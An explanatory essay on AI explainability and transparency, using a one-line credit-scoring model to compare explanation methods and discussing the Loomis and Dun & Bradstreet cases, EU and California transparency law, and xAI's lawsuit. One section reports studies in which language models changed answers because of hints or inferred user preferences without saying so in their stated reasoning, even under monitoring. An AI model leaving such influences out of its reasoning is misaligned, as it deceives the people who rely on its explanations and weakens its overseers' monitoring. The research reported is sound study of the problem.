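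The first two columns of the applicant's row look similar, but they differ if the scoring company admits that it cannot tell which facts lowered the score. The refusal is then not transparent by UNESCO's standard. The OECD's principle allows the bank to leave out the factors, but not the information the applicant needs to challenge the refusal. The system would get a low grade for explanation on the IEEE's scales, but the company would meet the standard's purpose by reporting that grade accurately.

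The third definition would help a regulator most. Logs and test results could show whether postcodes were acting as a proxy for race, if they covered the right groups. Even a large number of clear refusal letters would not show this. But a company could give the regulator the logs and test results and still send the applicant a letter saying only that the application had been unsuccessful.

The public gets little information under any of the three definitions. For example, none clearly entitles a reporter to know how often the scores are wrong for borrowers under 25. The reporter would have to hope that the company considered its error rates limitations worth publishing, or that it had released a model card with results by age.

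Jobin's method would record the same answer for all three columns, that the document endorses transparency. To inform the applicant, the regulator and the public, a government would have to write a separate duty for each and say whether the bank or the scoring company must carry it out.

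## Can explanations do what the definitions ask?

A duty to explain, however carefully written, can be met only if the explanation is accurate, the recipient understands it, and an affected person can use it to challenge the decision. Researchers have found problems with all three, and the difficulties arise even with models much simpler than a neural network.

### One refusal, several true explanations

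Suppose the scoring company's entire model is one line of arithmetic:

Score = 2 × income in tens of thousands − 3 × missed payments + years at current address

The bank approves anyone who scores 5 or more. The applicant earns 30,000 a year, has missed two payments and moved house a year ago. The score is 6 − 6 + 1 = 1, so the bank refuses the loan.

The bank could explain the refusal by comparing the applicant with an average one.

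| | Applicant | Average applicant | Points lost against the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 30,000 | 40,000 | 2 |
| Missed payments | 2 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Years at address | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Score | 1 | 11.5 | 10.5 |

The applicant lost 4.5 of the 10.5 points, or 43 per cent, because of missed payments. This is the largest share, so the bank would probably give missed payments as the main reason in its letter. Time at the address is a close second.

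The bank could instead list the changes that would have led to approval. An income of 50,000 (score 5), a record with no missed payments (score 7), or four more years at the address (score 5) would each have been enough. By this method, income is as good a reason for the refusal as missed payments, although it lowered the applicant's score the least in the comparison with the average.

All these statements are true, and the model is simple enough for anyone to check the sums. The comparison shows how the applicant differs from other people, and the list shows how the applicant could have reached the cut-off.

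### Sharing out the points

The table is a small example of feature attribution, a family of methods that divide a model's output among its inputs. The calculation starts from a reference case, here the average applicant. It replaces the reference values with the actual applicant's values one at a time and records how much the score changes after each replacement.

The order of the replacements makes no difference in this model, but in many models it does. Suppose the company took two further points off anyone with both a low income and a recent move. This deduction would apply only once both facts had entered the calculation, so whichever entered last would be assigned both points. Shapley values, an idea from game theory behind a popular tool called SHAP, average the results over every possible order and would assign one point to each fact. Another tool, LIME, makes many small changes to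 the applicant's data, records how the score changes, and fits a simple formula to the results.

The choice of reference case can reverse an explanation. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list several common choices, including the average case and a case in which every value is zero. The applicant's income adds six points when measured from zero but subtracts two when measured from the average. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method relies on such assumptions, and that researchers who report attributions should state them.

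US credit law requires lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal, but it leaves the same choice open. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) describe official guidance that suggests two ways to find those reasons. A lender can compare the applicant with the average of all applicants or of those who only just passed.

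Suppose the people who only just passed earn 45,000 on average, with two missed payments and two years at their address, which gives a score of 5. The applicant scores four points lower, three because of income and one because of time at the address. Missed payments explain none of the gap, because the applicant missed the same number. The lender could therefore list missed payments first in its letter or leave them out, and cite official guidance either way. Barocas and colleagues add that it is unclear whether lenders use these methods.

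### The smallest change that would have worked

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have changed a decision, such as "An income of 50,000 would have been enough." In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed that organisations give people such explanations for every automated decision, favourable or not. The aim was to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better result next time, without anyone having to explain how the model works internally.

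To find a counterfactual, a computer searches for altered data that would produce the desired score while staying as close as possible to the applicant's real data. In symbols, it looks for the altered data x′ that minimise

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f is the model, x is the applicant's real data, y′ is the desired score, and d measures the distance between the real and the altered data. The number λ sets how much weight the search gives to reaching the desired score, and the computer raises λ until the score for the altered data is close enough to y′.

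Someone has to choose how to measure distance, because money and years have no obvious common scale. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the amount that input typically varies between people. If incomes typically vary by 10,000, missed payments by one and time at an address by four years, the higher income and the clean payment record are each a change of size 2. Four more years at the address is a change of size 1, so the search would pick that. The resulting explanation is correct but not much help to someone who needs a car next month.

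In one test, Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. They then looked for changes to a student's data that would raise a low prediction to average. With a crude measure of the size of a change, one student's grade average had to rise from 2.7 to an impossible 8.4. With the measure they recommend, that student's grade average stayed at 2.7 and the exam score had to rise from 18.3 to 34.9.

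For both black students in the examples, the smallest change that would have altered the prediction included changing their race to white, which showed that the prediction depended on race. But a counterfactual that doesn't change race does not prove that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of the facts behind a decision. Wachter and colleagues think large-scale statistical analysis is generally a better way to find systematic bias.

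A change in the data is also not the same as an action a person can take, as Barocas and colleagues point out. Suppose the applicant finds a job that pays 50,000 but has to move house to take it. Time at the address falls to zero, the score is 4, and the bank refuses again. If the applicant instead stays put and their pay rises by 5,000 each year, they will qualify after two years with a score of 8 − 6 + 3 = 5, although this was not one of the three counterfactuals. Both calculations assume that the company doesn't change the model in the meantime.

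### Which explanation do people get?

Someone who wants to challenge a refusal may need more than one explanation. Suppose one of the applicant's two missed payments belongs to somebody else. The comparison with the average would lead the applicant to check the payment record and find the mistake. It would not show them that the corrected score is only 4, which is still too low for approval. A counterfactual would show that they also need to earn 35,000.

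Neither explanation helps if the applicant thinks time at an address should not count at all, because it penalises tenants. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) describes the computer scientist Ed Felten's distinction between people who want an explanation because a system is secret or complex and people who understand how it works but want to know how it can be consistent with the law or with morality. The tenant is in the second group and needs the company's reasons for using the factor, which Vredenburgh calls a normative explanation.

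The guidelines rarely specify which of these explanations people should get, and the OECD leaves the choice to companies. Wachter and colleagues found that the GDPR contains little indication of what an explanation is for, which has left courts to work out what counts as one.

Barocas and colleagues see no natural way to choose between principal reasons and counterfactuals, and they warn that the choice gives lenders a lot of power. A bank could pick whichever explanation suits it without saying anything false.

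A guideline could remove most of that freedom by requiring a company to disclose the points for each factor, the reference case and several counterfactuals. For the one-line model, this would fit on half a page. But it would also reveal the whole model, because anyone could work out the company's formula by dividing the points lost on each factor in the table by the difference between the two applicants on that factor.

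### When the methods disagree

Nobody can trace a large model's calculations by hand, so companies use software to estimate which inputs mattered. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies who used such tools. Twenty-one had often seen different methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. One recalled a loan refusal that a bankruptcy had made more likely according to one method and less likely according to another.

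The team then compared six methods on several models. On a neural network trained on COMPAS data, ten of the 15 possible pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. The methods generally disagreed more on the records of 1,000 German loan applicants, perhaps because those records had 20 features and the COMPAS data only seven. On images, however, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely.

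Some of these conflicts arise between correct explanations. A method that measures how sensitive the one-line model is to each input would rank missed payments first, income second and the address last, because their weights are 3, 2 and 1. The comparison with the average puts income last. A data scientist working with a neural network may be unable to tell a conflict like this from one caused by a mistake. When Krishna and colleagues asked practitioners how they dealt with conflicting explanations, in 86 per cent of responses the practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

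Running a popular tool is therefore not enough to meet NIST's principle of explanation accuracy. The scoring company could also test the explanation. If its letter gives missed payments as the main reason, the company can remove them from the file, run the model again and check whether the score rises as much as the letter implies.

### Do explanations improve decisions?

An accurate explanation can still fail to help the people who use a system. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran experiments with 3,800 participants. In the first, 1,250 people estimated the prices of New York apartments, most with a model's help. Some could see the model's formula and others saw only its predictions, and the model used either two features or eight. Everyone with a model saw the same apartments and predictions, so any difference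 in their behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

People who saw the formula of a two-feature model were the best at guessing the model's predictions, so they had understood it. But they did not follow those predictions more closely than people who saw an eight-feature model without its formula followed theirs, even though following the model would have made them more accurate on typical apartments.

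The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high. People who could see the model's formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not. Information overload seems to have been the cause, because the difference essentially disappeared in a later experiment where the researchers pointed out the unusual layout. A bank might therefore do better to tell its staff what is unusual about an applicant than to show them the formula.

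Fluent explanations written by language models may make the problem worse. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared people who saw only an AI's prediction with people who also saw an explanation. The explanations made people rely on the AI more, but much of the increase came when the AI was wrong, and the accuracy of their decisions did not meaningfully change.

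This is consistent with earlier research, described in *Adjust for Trust* (2025), in which people tended to believe long, plausible explanations without checking whether they were accurate or logical. *Adjust for Trust* hypothesizes that supporting explanations work better if people get them only when their trust in the AI is low.

Studies can also easily credit an explanation with an effect that comes from the prediction. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), the researchers revealed information in stages to measure the two effects separately. They conclude that the best kind of support depends on the task, and that studies should measure both how well people recover from the AI's errors and how confident they feel.

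According to the review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), most studies of this kind recruit crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay. Experienced loan officers might do better. The studies also test people who use AI to make decisions, whereas UNESCO and the OECD want explanations that help the people affected by those decisions. An explanation that doesn't make a loan officer more accurate could still help an applicant spot a missed payment that isn't theirs.

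### Can a language model explain itself?

Suppose the bank uses a language model to read applications and recommend a decision. Many such models write out step-by-step reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. This looks like the kind of explanation the guidelines call for, as long as it includes whatever influenced the answer.

Researchers test this by adding a hint to a question. If the model changes its answer to match the hint, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran this test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude's reasoning mentioned the hints that had influenced its answers only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39 per cent.

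Young repeated the test with 12 models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with hints that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured it. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times and acknowledged the hint in about 70 per cent of those cases. Among the models, the rate ranged from 40 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Among the types of hint, it was lowest, at 36 per cent, for a claim that the model had given the same answer before.

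The higher figures are not good evidence that models have improved. DeepSeek-R1 itself scored 75 per cent in Young's test. Young suggests possible reasons: the hints were more explicit than Anthropic's, the model may have changed, and the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement. Classifying the same responses differently raised the overall rate from 70 to 83 per cent. The exact percentages therefore mean little, but in both studies the models regularly omitted something that had changed their answer.

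The final answers omitted the hint even more often than the reasoning did. In a rough keyword search, Young found signs of the hint in about 88 per cent of the reasoning but only 29 per cent of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. If the bank sent the applicant only the final answer, the applicant could miss a factor that the model had stated in its reasoning.

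Omissions are also more common in conditions closer to office work. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 models clues about what a user might prefer to hear. All 15 were less likely to write down a decision to tailor the answer when the clue came from a tool, such as an email search, than when it was in the user's message. They were also less likely to do so when they had to infer the preference from raw material such as old emails.

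If a loan officer's emails show a dislike of self-employed applicants, a model that searches them could adjust its recommendation to suit the officer without recording this in its reasoning. Gema and colleagues also told the models that someone would monitor their reasoning, but this did not reliably solve the problem.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a model's stated reasoning can leave out a hint and still be faithful, because any short account of a complex computation is incomplete. When they gave models more room to reason, the models mentioned hints much more often, up to 90 per cent of the time in some settings. This is a good reason not to call every incomplete explanation false, but it helps the applicant less, who cannot challenge a factor that the explanation leaves out, however accurate the rest is.

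In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) advise against treating written reasoning as a sufficient explanation without further checks, though they still consider it useful for communication and monitoring. One check is to remove a suspected factor from the application and run the model again.

### Does an explainable model have to be less accurate?

The OECD and the EU expert group both accept that explainability can reduce accuracy. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that this trade-off is often a myth. When the data consist of meaningful facts, such as income and missed payments, a model that people can follow often predicts about as well as an opaque one. Rudin would therefore use such a model for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain an opaque one. A separate explanation of an opaque model must be wrong in some cases, because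 an explanation that always matched the model could replace it.

In Rudin's best-known example, three rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition to explain opaque models of loan risk. Rudin's team entered a model that needed no separate explanation and reported that it was about as accurate as the opaque ones.

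Other evidence supports Rudin for this kind of data. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues cite several studies in which simple models matched complex ones, and their own two-feature model was almost as accurate as their eight-feature one. *Interpretable machine learning* (2019), however, says that easier-to-understand models sometimes predict less accurately. For photographs, speech and free text, simple models are usually far less accurate.

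A credit score calculated from a table of facts is therefore one of the weaker cases for an opaque model. If the scoring company says it needs an opaque model, it can train a simple one on the same records and publish the difference in accuracy. A regulator could then decide whether, for example, three fewer defaults per thousand loans justify losing a clear explanation.

### Is tested reliability enough?

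The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that, in medicine, proven accuracy can matter more than explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it worked. Because medical theories are often incomplete or wrong, a treatment with a convincing explanation can still harm patients, so London would rather rely on careful testing.

Scott Robbins, also a philosopher, argued in the same year that the principle of explicability has the wrong target. A decision with serious consequences may need an explanation, whoever or whatever makes it, and many uses of AI need none. He also argued that to judge whether an explanation is acceptable, people must already know which considerations should count, in which case they could write ordinary rules instead of using machine learning. The second argument seems too strong for lending, because a regulator can know that debts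 should count and race should not without knowing how many points to deduct for each debt.

London's argument is persuasive for the bank, which mainly needs to know how often the score is right. The user experiments support it, since explanations did little to help people catch a model's errors. The applicant's position is different, because good average accuracy does not rule out a mistake in their own file. The bank could reasonably rely on test results when it chooses a model and still owe each applicant an explanation.

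### Do people explain themselves any better?

The philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that demands for AI transparency often involve a double standard, because human decision-makers are opaque too. In a 1977 study, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right. They gave reasons such as quality, and nearly all denied that the position could have influenced them, so they would have scored close to zero in a test like Anthropic's.

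Zerilli's group concluded that people should expect roughly the same kind of reasons from machines as from each other, rather than an account of the machines' internal workings. Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied in 2022 that some situations justify a higher standard for algorithms.

Credit scoring is plausibly one of them. A prejudiced loan officer affects applicants at one branch, while a flaw in a popular scoring model affects applicants at every bank that buys the score. The model is also much easier to test, because the company can change the postcode in a file and run the model again in seconds, while a loan officer cannot forget a postcode and decide again. That is a reason to demand more tests of the model, but not a description of its weights that no applicant could read. If the bank has to give reasons when it relies on a low score, it should also have to give them when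 a loan officer refuses the same person on a hunch.

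## When trade secrets limit what must be explained

A company may know exactly why its model turned someone down and still not want to tell them. The half-page that would fully explain the one-line credit model, for example, would also give a rival the formula. EU law treats information as a trade secret if it is not generally known in the trade, has commercial value because it is secret, and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The weights of a scoring model will usually qualify, and the OECD exempts proprietary code on the assumption that they may. Trade secret status does not settle whether the secret should outweigh the explanation, and courts in Wisconsin and Luxembourg have answered that question very differently.

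### Why companies want secrecy

A credit-scoring company might spend years collecting repayment records and finding out which facts predict default. If it had to publish the resulting formula, a competitor could sell the same score the next month without paying for the research. A patent protects an invention for about twenty years in exchange for publishing it, but formulas are hard to patent. Companies therefore rely on secrecy, which protects them only until the secret gets out. A court can order disclosure later but can't undo it, which is a fair reason to be careful about requiring it.

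AI developers say the same about training data. According to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, called its datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public". With a list of sources, a competitor would know where to look and would avoid spending time and money on data that proved useless.

An applicant who learns the three main factors in a decision cannot rebuild a model with several hundred variables, but a rival could learn more by sending in thousands of invented applications and collecting the replies. The computer scientist Smitha Milli and colleagues showed in 2019 that someone can reconstruct a model with far fewer queries if they can also see how sensitive each output is to each input. A refusal letter reveals much less than that, but the risk of copying grows as the letters become more detailed.

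Companies also worry that people will game their systems. If applicants knew that a high bank balance on the day they applied earned points, they could borrow from a relative, and the balance would soon stop predicting repayment. This is a good reason to hide factors that are easy to change and only loosely connected with repayment, but not to hide the fact that missed payments count, because someone who responds by paying on time has become a better borrower.

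### Secrets in criminal trials

The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler argued in 2018 that companies should not be able to use trade secrecy to withhold evidence from criminal defendants. Police forces, forensic laboratories and prisons buy software from private companies, some of which have refused to let defence experts examine it.

Wexler's main point was that the usual reason for secrecy hardly applies to a defendant, who is not a business rival. A judge can also issue a protective order, which lets the defendant's lawyers and experts study the material for the case but forbids any other use. Courts already use these orders in lawsuits between direct competitors, who have much more to gain from a leak than a defendant does.

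Wexler also described the case of Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York with a nearly perfect record of rehabilitation. The parole board turned him down in 2016 after COMPAS, the program that estimates the risk of reoffending, gave him a high score. Rodríguez found that one of the answers used to calculate the score was wrong. But the developer kept the weight of each answer secret, so he could not show how much the mistake affected his score, and nobody corrected it. He won parole the following year despite the score.

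Some courts now share Wexler's view. In *United States v. Ellis*, a court ordered Cybergenetics, which makes software for analysing DNA, to disclose its code to the defence because the company's interest in secrecy did not override the defendant's rights.

The argument is harder to apply to the refused loan. Lawyers and an expert witness may be worth paying for when someone faces prison, but hardly anyone would hire them over a car loan. If anyone examines the scoring model for the applicant, it will probably have to be a regulator.

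### A secret score at sentencing

COMPAS was also at issue in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), in which the Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed judges to consider its scores at sentencing. Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for the sentencing judge included three COMPAS scores, all of which put Loomis at high risk. The judge cited the risk assessment as one reason for ruling out probation and imposed sentences that included six years in prison.

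Loomis argued that he had a right to be sentenced on accurate information, and that he could not check the scores because the developer, Northpointe, would not disclose how it calculated them. The court agreed that he had this right but found that the nondisclosure did not violate it, because Loomis had seen the same report as the judge. The report listed 21 questions and answers, including the number of times police had arrested him (12), and he could have pointed out any wrong answers. He could also have argued that other facts showed the scores to be inaccurate.

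Rodríguez found a wrong answer, but finding it did not help him. An applicant who knows the one-line credit model can see that removing a missed payment adds three points, whereas Loomis could not have known whether removing an arrest would lower his score from ten to nine or to four.

Secrecy also hindered the court. Loomis believed that COMPAS counted being male as a risk factor, while the state said it only compared men with other men. The court never established who was right, but held that taking gender into account made the scores more accurate. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was "a significant problem". The judges had repeatedly asked both sides how the program worked and received few answers. Northpointe had offered to file a brief, but the court refused it over Abrahamson's dissent.

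The court did limit how judges can use the scores. They may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. A score also cannot be the deciding factor in whether someone can safely be supervised in the community, and the judge has to give independent reasons for the sentence. Any report that includes a COMPAS score must carry five written cautions:

- The developer has used its proprietary rights to withhold how the program weighs factors and calculates scores.
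- The scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- Nobody has yet validated the program on Wisconsin's population.
- Northpointe developed COMPAS for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

Loomis's sentence stood because the sentencing judge said it would have been the same without the scores. The US Supreme Court declined to hear *Loomis v. Wisconsin* in 2017.

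The limits on use protect defendants more than the cautions do, because a judge who reads that the scores may be too high for some defendants still cannot tell whether a particular defendant's score is too high. The reasons for secrecy were also weak in this case. COMPAS relies largely on criminal history, which nobody can change to get a lower score. One of the studies Abrahamson cited also found that a model using only gender, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests performed as well as COMPAS. The formula may have been valuable to Northpointe, but the public would probably have lost little if defence experts had seen it.

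### A secret score for a phone contract

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a woman known in court papers as CK a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet had found that she could not afford it. She complained to the data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the assessment. Dun & Bradstreet went to court, arguing that a trade secret protected anything beyond what it had already told her.

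CK relied on Article 15 of the GDPR, which lets people obtain a copy of the data a company holds about them. Where a decision is automated, they can also obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers had argued for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, since the GDPR uses the word "explanation" only in a recital. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that Article 15 does give people that right.

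The company has to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company cannot refuse to explain because its system is too complicated, and the duty has no qualifier like the OECD's "where feasible and useful".

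The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell CK how far the result would have changed with different personal data. This closely resembles the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues proposed. It also removes much of the conflict with trade secrets, because a sentence such as "An income of 50,000 would have been enough" reveals very little of the formula.

An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted CK to have more information, including the formula, the value assigned to CK for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after CK's own. With these, CK could have checked whether the explanation was true. CK had good reason to check, because the information from Dun & Bradstreet suggested that CK's credit was very good, while the assessment behind the refusal had indicated the opposite. The company's statement that it gave certain social and demographic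 data "equal weighting" did not explain the difference.

The Court of Justice ruled that if a company believes the requested information contains a trade secret, or other people's personal data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court. That body then weighs the interests in the case and decides how much the person may see. The Court did not say that CK must receive everything on the expert's list. Austria had a rule that trade secrets would normally defeat a request for access, and the Court held that the GDPR does not permit such a rule.

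A regulator can therefore read the formula without publishing it, since the GDPR binds the regulator's staff to professional secrecy. It can also detect when an explanation doesn't match the calculation, which the applicant usually can't. But the procedure is slow. An Austrian court found against Dun & Bradstreet in October 2019, and more than five years later CK was still trying to have that decision enforced. The Court also gave little guidance on how to weigh a secret against an explanation, so authorities in different countries may well decide differently.

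Loomis faced prison but was entitled to less information about how he was scored than a customer in Vienna who wanted a phone contract. The comparison is a little unfair, because the Wisconsin judges had to decide whether the constitution forbade using the score, while the European judges were interpreting a law that already gave people access to such information. Still, Northpointe could decide for itself what to withhold, and even the judges never saw how its software weighted each factor. Dun & Bradstreet has to show the information it wants to withhold to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer can see.

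### What the bank has to add

The GDPR right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, so a bank might try to avoid it by having a loan officer sign each refusal. The Court of Justice largely closed this gap in 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The scoring company would then owe the loan applicant an explanation of the score.

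Article 86 of the AI Act places a separate duty on the deployer, which is the bank. When a decision based on a high-risk system significantly affects someone, and they believe it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. They can do so even if a loan officer had the final say. The article covers nearly all the high-risk uses on the Act's list, including credit scoring, but only where EU law does not already provide the same right. Applicants probably cannot rely on Article 86 until the Act's rules for credit scoring apply in December 2027.

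Together, the two laws settle who must explain what, which UNESCO and the OECD left vague. The scoring company must explain how it arrived at 540, and the bank must explain what it did with the number. Neither can just refer the applicant to the other. The bank's explanation may contain little detail, though. The bank could truthfully say that the score was the main reason for the refusal and that it refuses anyone who scores below 600, without knowing why this applicant scored 540.

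### Who learns what about a general-purpose model

The scoring company may not know everything about its own product either, if it built it on a larger developer's general-purpose model. Article 53 of the AI Act, which has applied to new models since August 2025, requires developers of such models to inform three audiences.

| Audience | What the developer provides | How the Act protects secrets |
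|---|---|---|
| The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request | Design choices, training methods, test results, computing power and energy use | Officials must keep it confidential |
| Companies that build on the model | What it can and cannot do, acceptable uses, architecture, size, and the type and origin of its training data | The developer may protect trade secrets and confidential business information |
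| The public | A summary of the content used for training | The summary can be broad instead of technically detailed |

Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights and basic technical details, are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. They must still publish the summary. Under Article 53, people affected by decisions, such as the loan applicant, receive only the information available to the public.

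The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, offers developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Its transparency chapter is mostly a form, with each item marked for the AI Office, national authorities or companies that build on the model. Those companies receive their items without asking, and the developer should normally answer requests for more within 14 days. Officials must request their items, explain why they need them, and ask only for what is strictly necessary. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and IBM signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so both must demonstrate their transparency another way.

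Article 78 requires anyone involved in applying the Act to keep trade secrets confidential, expressly including source code. Authorities must also delete what they collect once they no longer need it. The article keeps the exceptions in the EU's trade secrets directive, including one for people who reveal wrongdoing in the public interest.

The public summary follows a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. The developer names the main public datasets it used and lists the top 10 per cent of the domains it scraped, measured by the amount of content taken. Smaller companies list fewer domains. For licensed data, the developer has to say only that it has licences, not with whom. It reports the size of the training text as one of three ranges, and the middle one runs from a billion to ten trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A newspaper could probably learn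 from the list that a developer had scraped its website heavily, but an illustrator could not learn whether a particular drawing was in the data.

The Act's approach is similar to the one in the Dun & Bradstreet judgment. A developer can keep a secret from the public but may still have to disclose it to officials. This approach works only if officials ask for the documents and understand them, and the public cannot easily check whether they do.

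### California's law and xAI's challenge

California's law on training data, AB 2013, has no separate channel for trade secrets. Since 1 January 2026, developers of generative AI available to Californians have had to post a "high-level summary" of their training data on their websites. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), the summary must address 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, when the developer collected the data, and whether the datasets contain copyrighted material or personal information. The law covers systems released since 2022 and has no exemption for small companies. It does not specify how detailed the summary must be.

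xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It argued that AB 2013 takes its trade secrets without compensation, forces it to speak in violation of the First Amendment, and is too vague to follow. The next day it posted a summary that, it said, revealed no trade secrets. It maintained that full compliance would require more.

On 4 March 2026 a federal judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to suspend California's AI training data law while xAI's case against it continued. The trade secret claim failed at this stage because xAI had not identified a secret, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). The company had argued that differences between developers' datasets matter to competition, but had not said that its own datasets were unique or unusually large, or that it cleaned its data in a distinctive way. The judge accepted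 that a dataset could be a trade secret, but criticized "generalizations and hypotheticals" in his order, which is quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026).

xAI came closer on free speech. Bernal thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, meaning information that helps people decide what to buy or use, which governments can regulate more easily than other speech. He said xAI's claim that no consumer could make use of such information strained credulity. He also found a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win this part of the case eventually, because the evidence did not yet show whether the law demands more than it needs to. A possibility was not enough to suspend the law.

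In *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, Sokhansanj (2026) points out that OpenAI and Anthropic posted summaries of their training data without suing, and that OpenAI's is particularly general. If California accepts summaries like these, the law will be easier to defend in court, because xAI will find it hard to show that compliance would destroy its trade secrets. But the public learns little from a vague summary. Popular AI reports that OpenAI's summary lists broad categories such as public material, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. That description would fit most of its competitors.

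xAI has a better argument about older models. Whether the state has taken a trade secret depends partly on whether its owner could reasonably have expected to keep it, and Sokhansanj notes that the law covers models released before it existed. A company that assembled a dataset in 2021 had no warning that it would have to describe it. Another California law, SB 53, avoids much of the problem by letting developers of the most powerful models redact trade secrets, as well as material that is sensitive for security, from the documents they publish. The cost is that the developer makes the first decision about what is secret.

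xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on 18 November 2026. California's lawyers had argued in writing that xAI had not named a specific secret it would have to publish. xAI replied that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. At the hearing, one of the judges, Danielle Forrest, asked the state where its power to demand information ends, which is a reasonable question about a law with 12 topics and no stated level of detail. As of 28 November the court had not published a decision, and the law remained in force. The appeal is only about whether to suspend AB 2013 for xAI in the meantime. The constitutional questions will go back to the lower court, which has paused its own proceedings.

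According to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, legal experts fear that a broad ruling for xAI, now called SpaceXAI, could still invalidate transparency laws well beyond California. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) summarises a brief asking the judges to apply a relaxed standard to laws that make companies publish accurate facts about their products.

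### Does secrecy follow commercial incentives?

If rivals could do serious damage with a description of a company's training data, most developers would probably not publish one. The Foundation Model Transparency Index is a rough check on this. Since 2023, a team of university researchers has graded large AI developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose, from the sources of their data to the energy they use in training. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies. The average was just under 41 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest mark in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14.

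The average score fell from 58 to 41, but the two figures are not directly comparable. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) changed the indicators for the first time and made several of them harder to satisfy. It also added four companies it had never scored before, all with low scores: DeepSeek got 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. Without them, the average would have been about 49.

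Companies also cooperated less. In 2024, 74 per cent of those contacted agreed to submit a report on their own practices, but only 30 per cent did in 2025. Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024 but left the researchers to gather the information in 2025. Mistral's score fell by 37 points and Anthropic's by five. A company that declines to submit a report is being less open, but that doesn't prove it has withdrawn anything it used to publish.

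But some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. Seven of the nine companies scored in both years lost points. Only IBM and Writer, which makes AI tools for businesses, gained.

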